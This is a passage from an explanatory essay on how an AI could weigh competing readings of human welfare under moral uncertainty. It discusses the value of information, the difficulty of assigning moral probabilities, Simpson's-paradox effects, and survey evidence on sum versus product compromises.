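Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment on Armstrong's 2019 post that the robot in it can never learn more about its goal. He argued that if an AI can gather information, it is almost always worse to settle on the most likely reward, or the average, and maximise that. Armstrong agreed that an AI that ignores its chances to learn will go wrong.

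The running example shows how much it could be worth to learn which reading is right. If the AI gave the readings equal probabilities and had to act now, it would choose the education programme and expect 7 points. If it could first find out which reading was right and choose the best option for it, it would expect 8.67. The difference, 1.67 points, is Armstrong's measure of splintering. When the weights are equal probabilities, his measure is also the most points an AI should give up to learn which reading is right. When it is zero, learning this would not change the choice.

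An AI that maximises the average while taking account of future learning therefore has reasons to ask questions, run small trials and avoid closing off options. These incentives are strongest when people would strongly disagree with a plan on some plausible reading. When a commenter relied on this point, Demski replied that the incentive can't be unlimited, or the AI would use a galaxy's resources to learn ever finer details of human preferences. Eventually, further questions will use more resources than the answers are worth. The AI will then maximise the average over the readings that remain, even if no available evidence can settle the differences between them.

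For welfare, that stage may come early, because more data about people's lives cannot show which reading is right. Philosophical argument may change people's minds, but it has not produced agreement so far. An AI that expected to learn the answer soon might wait indefinitely.

Thinking harder about values may still help if it reveals that the conflict was smaller than it looked. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) studies two parties who work out in more detail what they care about before bargaining, and proves that under its conditions both can expect to gain. In the extreme case, they start by sharing one resource equally, then discover that each cares only about a different aspect of it, and both payoffs double. Developers might find that the education programme lowers pleasure only because of long days and frequent exams, which they could change without losing much on the list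 of goods.

### Where would the probabilities come from?

People can check a weather forecaster's 30% by counting how often it rains when she gives that figure. No similar check exists for a claim that hedonism has a 30% chance of being true. Developers could survey philosophers or the public, but the answers would measure support for hedonism rather than its chance of being right.

They could also try to infer probabilities from people's choices, but this works only if people choose roughly as the averaging rule assumes. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, review evidence that people seldom do. In a classic test by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11%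 chance of $1 million. Both choices offer the same trade, an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, yet people refuse it in the first case and accept it in the second. The averaging rule can't fit both answers, whatever fixed values it gives the prizes. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that hypothetical choices are a poor guide to real ones, and that different ways of measuring attitudes to risk give inconsistent results.

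Exact probabilities are not always necessary. If the other two readings are equally likely, the education programme has the higher average when the pleasure reading's probability is below 44%, so people who put that probability anywhere from 10% to 40% can agree on the programme. A range such as 30% to 60% is harder to act on, because the average favours the education programme at the low end and the alternative at the high end.

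Probabilities that vary with the option create another problem. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, imagine a rescue robot in a burning hospital that can save either an unconscious patient or a store of scarce insulin. The robot's forecast of how many people the insulin would save is unreliable, so they give the theory that counts consequences less weight when the robot evaluates saving the insulin than when it evaluates saving the patient. They prove that when weights vary in this way, a broad class of averaging rules can reject an option that every theory prefers.

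Suppose option x scores 10 on one reading and 3 on another, and option y scores 9 and 2. Both readings favour x. But if the AI distrusts the first reading for x and gives it a weight of 10%, while giving it 50% for y, then x averages 3.7 and y wins with 5.5. Szabo and Modgil regard this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and they don't think it is necessarily a mistake. For readings of welfare, it looks like a mistake. An AI can avoid it by including doubts about a forecast in the score and using the same weights for every option.

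### Which compromises do people endorse?

Researchers can ask people which results they find acceptable instead of asking them for probabilities. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared the sum of several groups' gains with their product, the formula Demski mentioned. Participants read about three equal groups and three health proposals, then picked the "best compromise". In one scenario, a proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, while another cut it by $51 for everyone. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

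In scenarios where the two formulas disagreed, people mostly followed the product.

| | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| With a chart | 67–76% | 11–18% |
| Numbers only | 54% | 17% |

Guessing would give 33% for each. Participants who saw charts in which area represented the sum preferred the product too. People also preferred the product to the proposal that did best for the worst-off group, and to a sum with a penalty for inequality, at every strength of penalty where the two disagreed. Unlike a strict minimum, the product rewards gains to better-off groups, so it favours gains of 20, 60 and 60 over gains of 25 for everyone.

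This evidence supports a rule between the average and the minimum, but it bears only indirectly on welfare. The participants were American adults recruited online, and the words "best compromise" may have encouraged them to look for balance. Without charts, only 42% picked the proposal that both formulas favoured, so many may not have followed the numbers. More importantly, the outcomes went to different groups, and a group that gets almost nothing suffers a real loss, whereas nobody loses anything when an AI neglects a mistaken reading of one person's welfare. Fairness is therefore a weaker reason to balance readings of one person's welfare than to balance the interests of different people.

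Later studies have tested AI models more than people. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than their participants did, although it often departed from people's choices when the two formulas agreed. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), language models that had to allocate resources leaned strongly towards the largest total, often with severe inequality, and were easily persuaded to allocate differently. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) found that models agreed with people mainly when shares were extremely large or small. The models were much more likely than people to call an allocation fair on the grounds that nobody would want to swap shares. Training two models on human judgments mostly taught them to repeat the most common answer. Developers will therefore have to ask people to find out which compromises they endorse.

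Theorists have not settled on the product either. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) defines a compromise as the policy whose lowest score is highest, once both sides' scores are on a common scale. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) chooses the product over the average, which ignores balance, and the minimum, which can ignore real improvements. But it adds a penalty for results outside the range that all parties accept, because the product alone does not rule them out.

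*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) proves that no method of combining preferences can both satisfy the paper's rationality condition and agree with the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of gains. A product of expected scores also shares a weakness with the worst-case rule, because it can rank a coin toss between two options above both of them. Options scoring (9, 1) and (1, 9) each have a product of 9, but a fair toss between them has a product of 25. The average gives all three the same score of 5.
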